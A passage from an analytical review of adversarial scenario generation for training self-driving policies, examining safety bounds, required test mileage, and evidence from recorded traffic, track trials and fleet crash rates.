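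**The simulator must be exact.** The proof assumes that the current state, the ego vehicle's action and the other vehicles' paths fully determine the next state. It does not cover errors in the simulated physics, such as a real road being more slippery than the simulated one.

**The attacks must stay extremely close to the prior.** With a discount factor of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.1, the penalty is

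*1.414 × 0.99 / 0.01 × √0.1 × Vmax ≈ 44 × Vmax*

No policy can have a return below −*Vmax*, so a lower limit of around −43 *Vmax* rules nothing out. The penalty is less than *Vmax* only when the divergence is under about 0.00005. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 still leaves a penalty of 4 *Vmax*, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

The paper reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 for ADV-0 after two million steps. If this drift is the divergence in the theorem, the penalty would be about 73 *Vmax*. It may be a different quantity, because CAT has a drift of 0.11 even though its generator never changes.

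**The policy must train on what the generator proposes.** In practice, ADV-0 picks the more harmful paths from the generator's proposals, so the training traffic is further from the prior than the proposals are. In the example with the cut-in and the merge, this selection alone produces a divergence of about 2.4 at a temperature of 0.1, which gives a penalty of about 215 *Vmax*.

Much of the looseness comes from the proof, which adds up a possible error at every time step. ADV-0's attacker commits to one path per episode, so comparing the two distributions of paths once is enough. This gives a penalty of *Vmax · √(2 · KL)*, or 0.45 *Vmax* at a divergence of 0.1. The same reasoning limits the real crash probability to the crash probability under attack plus √(KL/2). For ADV-0's policies, which crashed in 28.9% of scenes under its own attacks, the limit at that divergence would be about 51%.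 A bound of this form cannot certify a crash rate lower than the one under attack, so using it to show that a policy crashes less than once in a million encounters would require the policy to crash less than once in a million attacks.

The appendix's "safety certificate" for costs such as collisions has the same weakness. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.1, it allows an extra cost of about 4,400 times the largest single-step cost, although the discounted total can never exceed 100 times that cost.

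The paper concludes more cautiously that training improves a lower bound on real performance. This is true while the generator stays fixed, because any gain against the attacks raises the bound by the same amount. But if the bound is far below the worst possible return, it can rise a lot without any change in the real return.

### How many miles a direct test would take

Driving on real roads avoids the problem of unknown frequencies, because the vehicle meets each kind of encounter as often as it really occurs there. The difficulty is the distance. If failures happen at a rate *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is *e^(−rn)*. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *r*, this probability has to fall to 5%, so

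*n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r*

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. For the 2023 US rate, which Li and colleagues give as 1.26 per 100 million miles, the required distance without a fatality would be 238 million miles.

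Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer because it requires about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 96 deaths. The mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* quotes a calculation that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 400 years. One contributor replies that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. Collecting enough miles is therefore hardest before release, the case that concerned Kalra and Paddock. A company with a large fleet already on the road can collect such evidence.

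Showing that retraining helped requires a comparison between two versions of the policy. If the original fails at rate *r₁* and the retrained version at rate *r₂*, each has to drive about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²*

miles. The constants give a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose the original policy has one crash per million miles, which is fairly close to the 1.9 that Feng and colleagues cite for average US drivers.

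| True effect of retraining | Miles for each version |
| --- | --- |
| Crash rate halved | 47 million |
| Cut by a third | 118 million |
| Cut by 20% | 353 million |
| Cut by 1% | 156 billion |
| Raised by half | 78 million |

For the 20% cut, the test would compare about 353 crashes with 282. The formula also assumes that both versions drive the same mix of roads. Otherwise, a difference in crash rates caused by the roads could be mistaken for a difference in how well the versions drive.

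Comparing a fleet with a known human rate takes fewer miles than comparing two fleets. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement in the death rate. It objects that the models behind such figures rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection matters most for a fleet with zero to ten fatal crashes. Over 5 billion miles there would be about 44 deaths, enough for the normal distribution to be a reasonable approximation.

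If weighting reduced the mileage as much as it did for Feng and colleagues on their two-lane highway, each version would need about 170,000 simulated miles instead of 353 million miles, but the result would be only as accurate as the traffic model. On the road, every retrained policy needs its own test miles, so testing an original policy and its successors from five rounds at this precision would take about 2.1 billion miles.

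## Tests on recorded traffic, test tracks and public roads

Comparing two policies directly on the road takes tens or hundreds of millions of miles, so researchers have looked for evidence from real traffic that requires less driving. The easiest option is to test the policies on dangerous moments from recordings. These dangers arose from how people actually drove, not from a scenario generator. But the policy under test still drives in a simulator, and the researchers still decide which recordings count as dangerous.

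### Near-misses in recorded dangers

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses 500 further scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset that its policies had not trained on. The researchers searched these scenes for four kinds of danger. The first depends on time to collision, which is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. The second depends on post-encroachment time, which is the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. The other two are hard braking or sudden changes in acceleration, and unusual patterns of movement.

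Policies trained in four ways then drove these scenes among simulated cars that react to the ego vehicle. The table gives the near-miss rate, which is the share of collision-free episodes in which the time to collision fell below one second or the distance fell below half a metre.

| Kind of danger | Share of the 500 scenes | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained on CAT attacks | Trained on heuristic attacks | Trained with ADV-0 |
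| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to collision under 0.4 s | 7.4% | 94.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 65.3% |
| Post-encroachment time under 1 s | 3.4% | 96.9% | 91.7% | 85.4% | 74.6% |
| Hard braking or jerky driving | 3.2% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 62.5% | 55.4% |
| Rare movement patterns | 5.2% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 68.0% | 58.6% |
| Average | | 89.5% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 63.5% |

Compared with training on recorded traffic, training with ADV-0 lowered the near-miss rate by 29%. Heuristic attacks lowered it by 17% and CAT by 7%. The four kinds cover 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes, so the test has at most 96. With so few scenes, CAT's gain of 6.5 percentage points is about 1.3 standard errors, while ADV-0's lead over CAT is about three.

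On recorded dangers, policies trained on heuristic attacks did better than those trained on CAT's, although CAT was slightly ahead in the same paper's crash tests. In the crash tests, the heuristic-trained policies completed less of their route (65.0% against 67.6%), and a more cautious car has fewer near-misses. The results on recorded dangers do not include route completion, so it is unclear how much of each gain comes from caution.

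The results also omit crash rates, and episodes with a crash are not counted as near misses. The policies trained on recorded traffic can have crashed in at most 10.5% of episodes, but ADV-0's could in principle have crashed in up to 36.5%. The other measurements make a crash rate that high unlikely. ADV-0 raised the average minimum time to collision from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds and cut the share of time in which the ego vehicle would have to brake harder than 6 m/s² to avoid a collision from 70% to 34%. It also made the driving smoother.

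The researchers repeated the test with the other cars replaying their recorded movements. Near-miss rates were lower than with reactive cars for all four kinds of training, at 85%, 75%, 69% and 61%. This is odd because replayed cars never yield. Some near-misses may have become collisions and so were no longer counted as near-misses, or the reactive cars may follow more closely than the people in the recordings did.

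It is also unclear how dangerous the scenes are. If 7.4% of nine-second scenes in ordinary traffic came within 0.4 seconds of a collision, a driver would come that close to one about every two minutes. Either the dataset contains far more close interactions than ordinary driving does, or the threshold also counts harmless moments, such as two cars passing each other on a bend. The braking measure has a similar problem, since a policy that needed emergency braking 70% of the time would be unlikely to complete most episodes without a crash.

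ADV-0's policies had also trained on fairly similar dangers. Of the attacks from its retrained generator, 69% had a critical time to collision and 25% belonged to rare clusters, compared with 54% and 14% for the original generator. The test therefore shows that training on generated versions of these dangers carries over to recorded ones, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of danger.

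The number of runs may also differ between methods. In scenes with a critical time to collision, CAT's near-miss rate is exactly 91 in 111 episodes, which corresponds to three runs of 37 scenes. The rates for ADV-0 and for training on recorded traffic fit neither three runs nor the five that the paper uses elsewhere.

### SEAL's case for real hard scenes

Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, argue that performance on real challenging scenes matters most. They object that many projects test a policy on attacks from the same generator used to train it. For their test, they used SafeShift, a program that scores how relevant each road user's movements are to safety, and chose 100 recordings of interacting road users with scores in the top fifth of the dataset. Replaying the recorded drive in the simulator succeeds in 97 of these scenes, so nearly all are solvable.

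SEAL itself is a generator that keeps CAT's 32 candidate paths but changes how it chooses and uses them. A neural network predicts two scores for each path, and SEAL adds them together:

*closeness = exp(−d / 8)*

*disturbance = 1 − exp(−D / 8)*

Here *d* is the smallest distance between the two cars in metres, and *D* is how far the attack shifts the ego vehicle from its earlier drive, added up over all time steps. The second score rewards attacks that force a swerve or hard braking without a collision. As written, it rises so quickly with *D* that it hardly separates a mild response from a violent one. Over 90 time steps, an average shift of 10 centimetres gives a score of 0.68, and half a metre gives over 0.99.

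The attacker follows the chosen path until shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger. It then reacts to the ego vehicle, using short manoeuvres from earlier simulations that ended in a collision or near-miss. Stoler and colleagues call these manoeuvres human-like, although they come from simulated cars controlled by rules.

They trained policies on 400 ordinary recordings, with and without attacks, and tested them in several settings. An episode ends when the ego vehicle reaches its goal, hits something or leaves the road, which includes crossing a yellow median line. The table gives trimmed averages over four training runs, so the percentages may not add up to 100%.

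| Test scenes | Training | Crashed | Left the road | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAT attacks | No attacks | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| CAT attacks | CAT | 32% | 40% | 32% |
| CAT attacks | SEAL | 32% | 24% | 42% |
| Ordinary recordings | No attacks | 21% | 28% | 48% |
| Ordinary recordings | CAT | 15% | 36% | 50% |
| Ordinary recordings | SEAL | 15% | 27% | 59% |
| Hard recordings | No attacks | 38% | 33% | 28% |
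| Hard recordings | CAT | 38% | 37% | 24% |
| Hard recordings | SEAL | 29% | 33% | 38% |

On its own attacks, CAT cut crashes by 30%, about as much as Zhang and colleagues originally reported. It did not cut crashes on the hard recordings, the test closest to what a safety engineer cares about, even though the simulator, dataset and learning algorithm stayed the same.

Even the gain on CAT's own attacks is doubtful. Crashes fell by 14 points, but road departures rose by 18, and the success rate stayed at 32%. Leaving the road ends an episode, so a car that swerves across the median can no longer crash, and the crash rate improves whether or not the swerve was safe. On a real road, some of these swerves might be sensible, such as briefly crossing a line to avoid a collision, but others would put the car in a ditch or in front of oncoming traffic.

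In the hard scenes, SEAL reduced crashes from 38% to 29% without increasing road departures, which stayed at 33%. Successes rose by ten points. With 100 scenes, the fall in crashes is about 1.4 standard errors if the two policies' crashes are independent, and somewhat more if they tend to crash in the same scenes. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The policy still failed in most of the scenes that the human driver had got through.

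### Attacks modelled on real crashes

The attackers in *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) learned from surveillance footage of real traffic accidents, whereas SEAL's learned from simulated collisions. The team started with about 1,000 videos and removed those with poor images, too little context or unavoidable collisions. Image-recognition software then reconstructed the approximate paths of 385 road users from the remaining crashes, which numbered about 144. The team labelled each manoeuvre as safe, neutral or unsafe, depending on whether it made the situation better or worse.

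So few crashes are not enough to train a generator. The team first trained a network on ordinary Waymo recordings to turn each road user's movement into a list of numbers, so that movements with similar effects on safety get similar lists. A program labelled these recordings by comparing what each driver did with what would have happened if the driver had stayed in the lane at the same speed. It labelled drivers unsafe if their actions raised the risk. The team then used the crash videos to adjust the last step of the network.

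RCG chooses an attack by taking the usual 32 candidate paths and keeping the six that come closest to the ego vehicle's earlier runs. It then picks the one that most resembles a stored collection of unsafe movements. These movements appear to come from the ordinary recordings, not the crash videos, so the real crashes would influence only how RCG measures resemblance. In one example, SEAL's attacker merges straight into the ego vehicle, while RCG's cuts in closely without hitting it.

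The team combined RCG with both CAT and SEAL and tested the resulting policies in seven settings, two with unmodified recordings and five with attacks.

| Training | Crashed | Left the road | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attacks | 39.0% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| CAT | 28.5% | 34.7% | 36.8% |
| CAT with RCG | 28.6% | 31.0% | 40.4% |
| SEAL | 31.3% | 28.9% | 39.8% |
| SEAL with RCG | 30.7% | 26.5% | 42.8% |

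RCG raised the success rate by an average of 9.2% in relative terms, almost entirely because the policies stayed on the road more often. This would make sense if policies learn to swerve from wild attacks and to make smaller corrections from more natural ones. Crash rates hardly changed, so adding crash data to the generator did not produce a policy that crashes less than one trained with the same generator without that data.

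The 9.2% also comes mostly from the five tests with attacks, where the success rate rose by an average of 11.1%, compared with 4.4% on the two sets of unmodified recordings. On the hard recordings, SEAL's success rate was 36.5% with or without RCG, while CAT's rose from 29.5% to 33.2% with RCG. The average gain on unmodified recordings was 1.6 percentage points, well below the variation between training runs.

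On the hard recordings, the success rate of CAT-trained policies had a standard deviation of 10.7 points over four runs. The SEAL paper reports a trimmed average of 24%, and the RCG paper reports an ordinary average of 29.5%. If both describe the same four runs, the best run must have reached at least 46%, far above any average in either paper for this test. Choosing a good training run might therefore matter more than choosing a generator, at least in these small experiments.

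### From simulated threats to real images

In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested their method, ScenGE, in a simulator, on real images and with a real vehicle. Only the first two tests involved a retrained policy.

In ScenGE, a language model takes a description of an ordinary situation and adds a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. The model can retrieve traffic rules, driving-test questions and 14 types of pre-crash situation. A second program then moves some background cars to block the ego vehicle's view or escape routes.

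In CARLA, the team trained a policy with the SAC algorithm on scenes from eight routes for each type of situation and tested it on scenes from two other routes. According to the text, training on ScenGE's scenes reduced the collision rate "by 3.1%", but the results table gives 0.031 as the collision rate after training, so the rate fell to 3.1%. The same error affects the overall driving score, which rose by 94.7% according to the text but is listed in the table as 0.947 after training.

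The table has no result for the policy before retraining, so the gain is unknown. The nearest comparison is the paper's earlier attack test, in which three kinds of policies that had not been trained on ScenGE's scenes crashed in them 82% of the time on average. If the SAC policy started near that rate, it improved greatly. Such a large improvement would also mean that almost all the test scenes were solvable, despite the blocked escape routes.

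In the table's comparison of ScenGE with other training scenes, policies trained on ChatScene's scenes crashed in 4.3% of tests and those trained on AdvSim's in 21.6%. If each test route had ten scenes, as in the attack test, there were 160 in total, and training on ScenGE's scenes led to about two fewer crashes than training on ChatScene's.

For the test on real images, the team hand-picked 140 nuScenes clips, each with some latent risk, such as a pedestrian standing at the roadside. They ran the original and retrained policies on these clips and compared the outputs with the human driver's path. The retrained policy's output was 21.7% closer to that path than the original's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the retrained policy makes safer decisions on real data.

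The measurement does not support that much, because a policy can move closer to the human path just by driving at a more typical speed. The risks were only latent, so the human driver may not have needed to respond. Distance from the human path was also misleading for UniAD on CriticalScenes. The test does show that something the policy learned in the simulator affects its output on camera images, which no test in MetaDrive can show.

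### What the vehicle trial tested

Liu and colleagues also recreated two ScenGE scenarios on a closed road, using a vehicle whose maker they do not name for commercial reasons. They ran each scenario 15 times at reduced speed. In one, a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstacle, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of the 15 runs. In the other, the vehicle turned left across the path of an accelerating scooter and failed to change its path in nine of the 15.

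The trial tested whether the scenarios are difficult for a real vehicle. The paper does not mention running a retrained policy on that vehicle, so the results don't show whether retraining improves real driving. They support only the claim that a language model and a simulator can find situations that also cause problems outside simulation. The failure rate is uncertain, since 11 failures in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 89%. A late reaction is also not the same as a collision, and the 30 drivers who rated ScenGE's scenes as highly plausible were watching videos of simulations.

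To estimate the gain on a track from a gain in simulation, a team would need to know how often the same software fails in both settings. It would also have to repeat on the track some scenarios that the software handled well in simulation, because a simulator can miss real failures as well as produce false ones.

In a made-up example, a policy fails in 40 of 100 simulated scenarios, and retraining reduces this to 20. On the track, 60% of simulated failures recur, and 5% of simulated successes turn into failures. The expected number of track failures is then

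*before: 0.60 × 40 + 0.05 × 60 = 27*

*after: 0.60 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 16*

The gain shrinks from 50% to 41%, which is still good, but the calculation assumes that retraining does not change how well the simulator predicts results on the track. Suppose the policy has partly learned to exploit the simulator, for example by braking later than real tyres would allow. If 15% of the retrained policy's simulated successes fail on the track, it has 24 failures instead of 16, and the gain is only 11%. A team can detect this only by testing both the original and the retrained policy on the track.

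### Moving a simulated policy into a van

A policy trained in MetaDrive or CARLA cannot be used directly on a real vehicle. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles related to the vehicle itself. First, many CARLA policies receive a perfect overhead map of their surroundings, whereas a real vehicle has to infer it from noisy, partly blocked camera images. Second, the same steering or throttle command moves a real vehicle differently from a simulated one, because its wheelbase, steering and tyres differ and its controls respond with a delay. The obstacles also make each other worse, because a policy gives unreliable commands when its input is unfamiliar, and the vehicle then carries them out in unfamiliar ways.

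Their system places a translation layer on each side of the policy. The first labels what each part of a single front camera's image shows and projects the labels onto the ground, producing the kind of overhead map the policy takes as input. The second, after about 30 minutes of calibration, converts the policy's output into physical commands suited to the vehicle. The policy also trains in the simulator for the changes to its input and output, one after the other.

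With this system, a policy trained in CARLA drove a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, without any training on real driving. It followed another car, avoided an obstacle and responded to stop signs. The policy had learned from a reward based on a vision-language model. Huang and colleagues present the trial as a proof of concept for the transfer, not as evidence that adversarial training makes a real vehicle safer.

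The project does provide a useful way to think about that question. It includes a theorem that limits the loss of performance in the move to a real vehicle to the sum of three error terms. Suppose a theorem of this kind guarantees that every policy's real return lies within *ε* of its simulated return. If retraining raised the simulated return by *G*, the real gain is then at least

*G − 2ε*

because the original policy may do better on the road than in simulation by *ε*, and the retrained one worse by *ε*. A transfer that is accurate enough to let a van drive sensibly may still be too inaccurate to preserve a small safety gain. With a simulated gain of 5 points and a possible error of 3 points for each policy, the real effect could be a loss of 1 point.

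Huang and colleagues also distinguish these errors of sensing and control from differences in the roads and traffic. Better cameras and calibration reduce sensing and control errors, but they do not correct a generator whose attacks look unlike anything real drivers do.

### Why fleet crash rates cannot isolate one training method

Vehicles that already carry passengers provide the most direct evidence about safety. A robotaxi company can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. This rate reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps, traffic rules, remote staff and choice of streets. Adversarial training may be one of dozens of factors, and a good overall record does not show which of them mattered.

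Comparing the same fleet before and after a software update is little better, because an update usually changes many things at once and the fleet's driving conditions change too. For example, a hypothetical fleet might have 2.1 crashes per million miles in the city and 0.6 on motorways. If motorways grow from 10% to 40% of its miles, the overall rate falls 23%, from 1.95 to 1.50 per million, without any improvement in the driving. The reported gains from many adversarial training methods in simulation are about this size. New weather, new cities and different hours of service can have similar effects in either direction.

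Even if a company corrects its crash rates for the kinds of road it has data on, it cannot easily correct for decisions about where to drive that it based on the software version. If engineers trust a retrained version more, they may send it into harder traffic. Its crash rate may then rise even though it drives better there than the old version would have.

Recalls are even less informative about training. A recall identifies a defect and a remedy, so it is good evidence that a particular failure can happen on real roads. It does not show whether the developer had trained on similar scenes, or how many other failures such training prevented. The number of recalls also depends on fleet size, how closely the company and the regulator look for defects, and how they define a defect. If the remedy is a new rule or a ban on certain roads, the absence of further failures is not evidence about retraining.

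Recalls can still show what a generator leaves out. A car can drive into a flooded road or misread a construction zone without any attacker involved. CAT, SEAL, RCG and ADV-0 all create danger by changing how another vehicle moves, so they would not produce either situation however many rounds are run. Even completely successful training against cut-ins might leave such failures as common as before.

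### A fair comparison on the road

To isolate the effect of adversarial training, a developer would have to train two versions of the software from the same starting point and for the same number of steps. One would train on adversarial scenarios and the other, the control, on an equal amount of ordinary or difficult recorded traffic. ADV-0's planner experiments lacked this control. The developer would then assign the versions to vehicles at random and run them on the same streets, at the same hours and with the same remote support.

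Counting less serious events, such as emergency braking, would make such a trial much shorter, because the number of miles needed is inversely proportional to how often the event happens. If emergency braking is a hundred times as common as a crash, detecting a halved rate takes about 470,000 miles for each version instead of 47 million. This works only if crashes fall along with emergency braking. After adversarial training they may not, because a policy that has learned to brake early for possible attackers may brake hard more often while crashing less. The developer could check this by running both versions in simulation on recordings of the fleet's own crashes and near-crashes.

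None of the retraining experiments described so far includes a randomised trial of this kind. The tests in ADV-0 and SEAL together come closest. They compare how policies with and without adversarial training handle the same recorded dangerous situations, but in a simulator.
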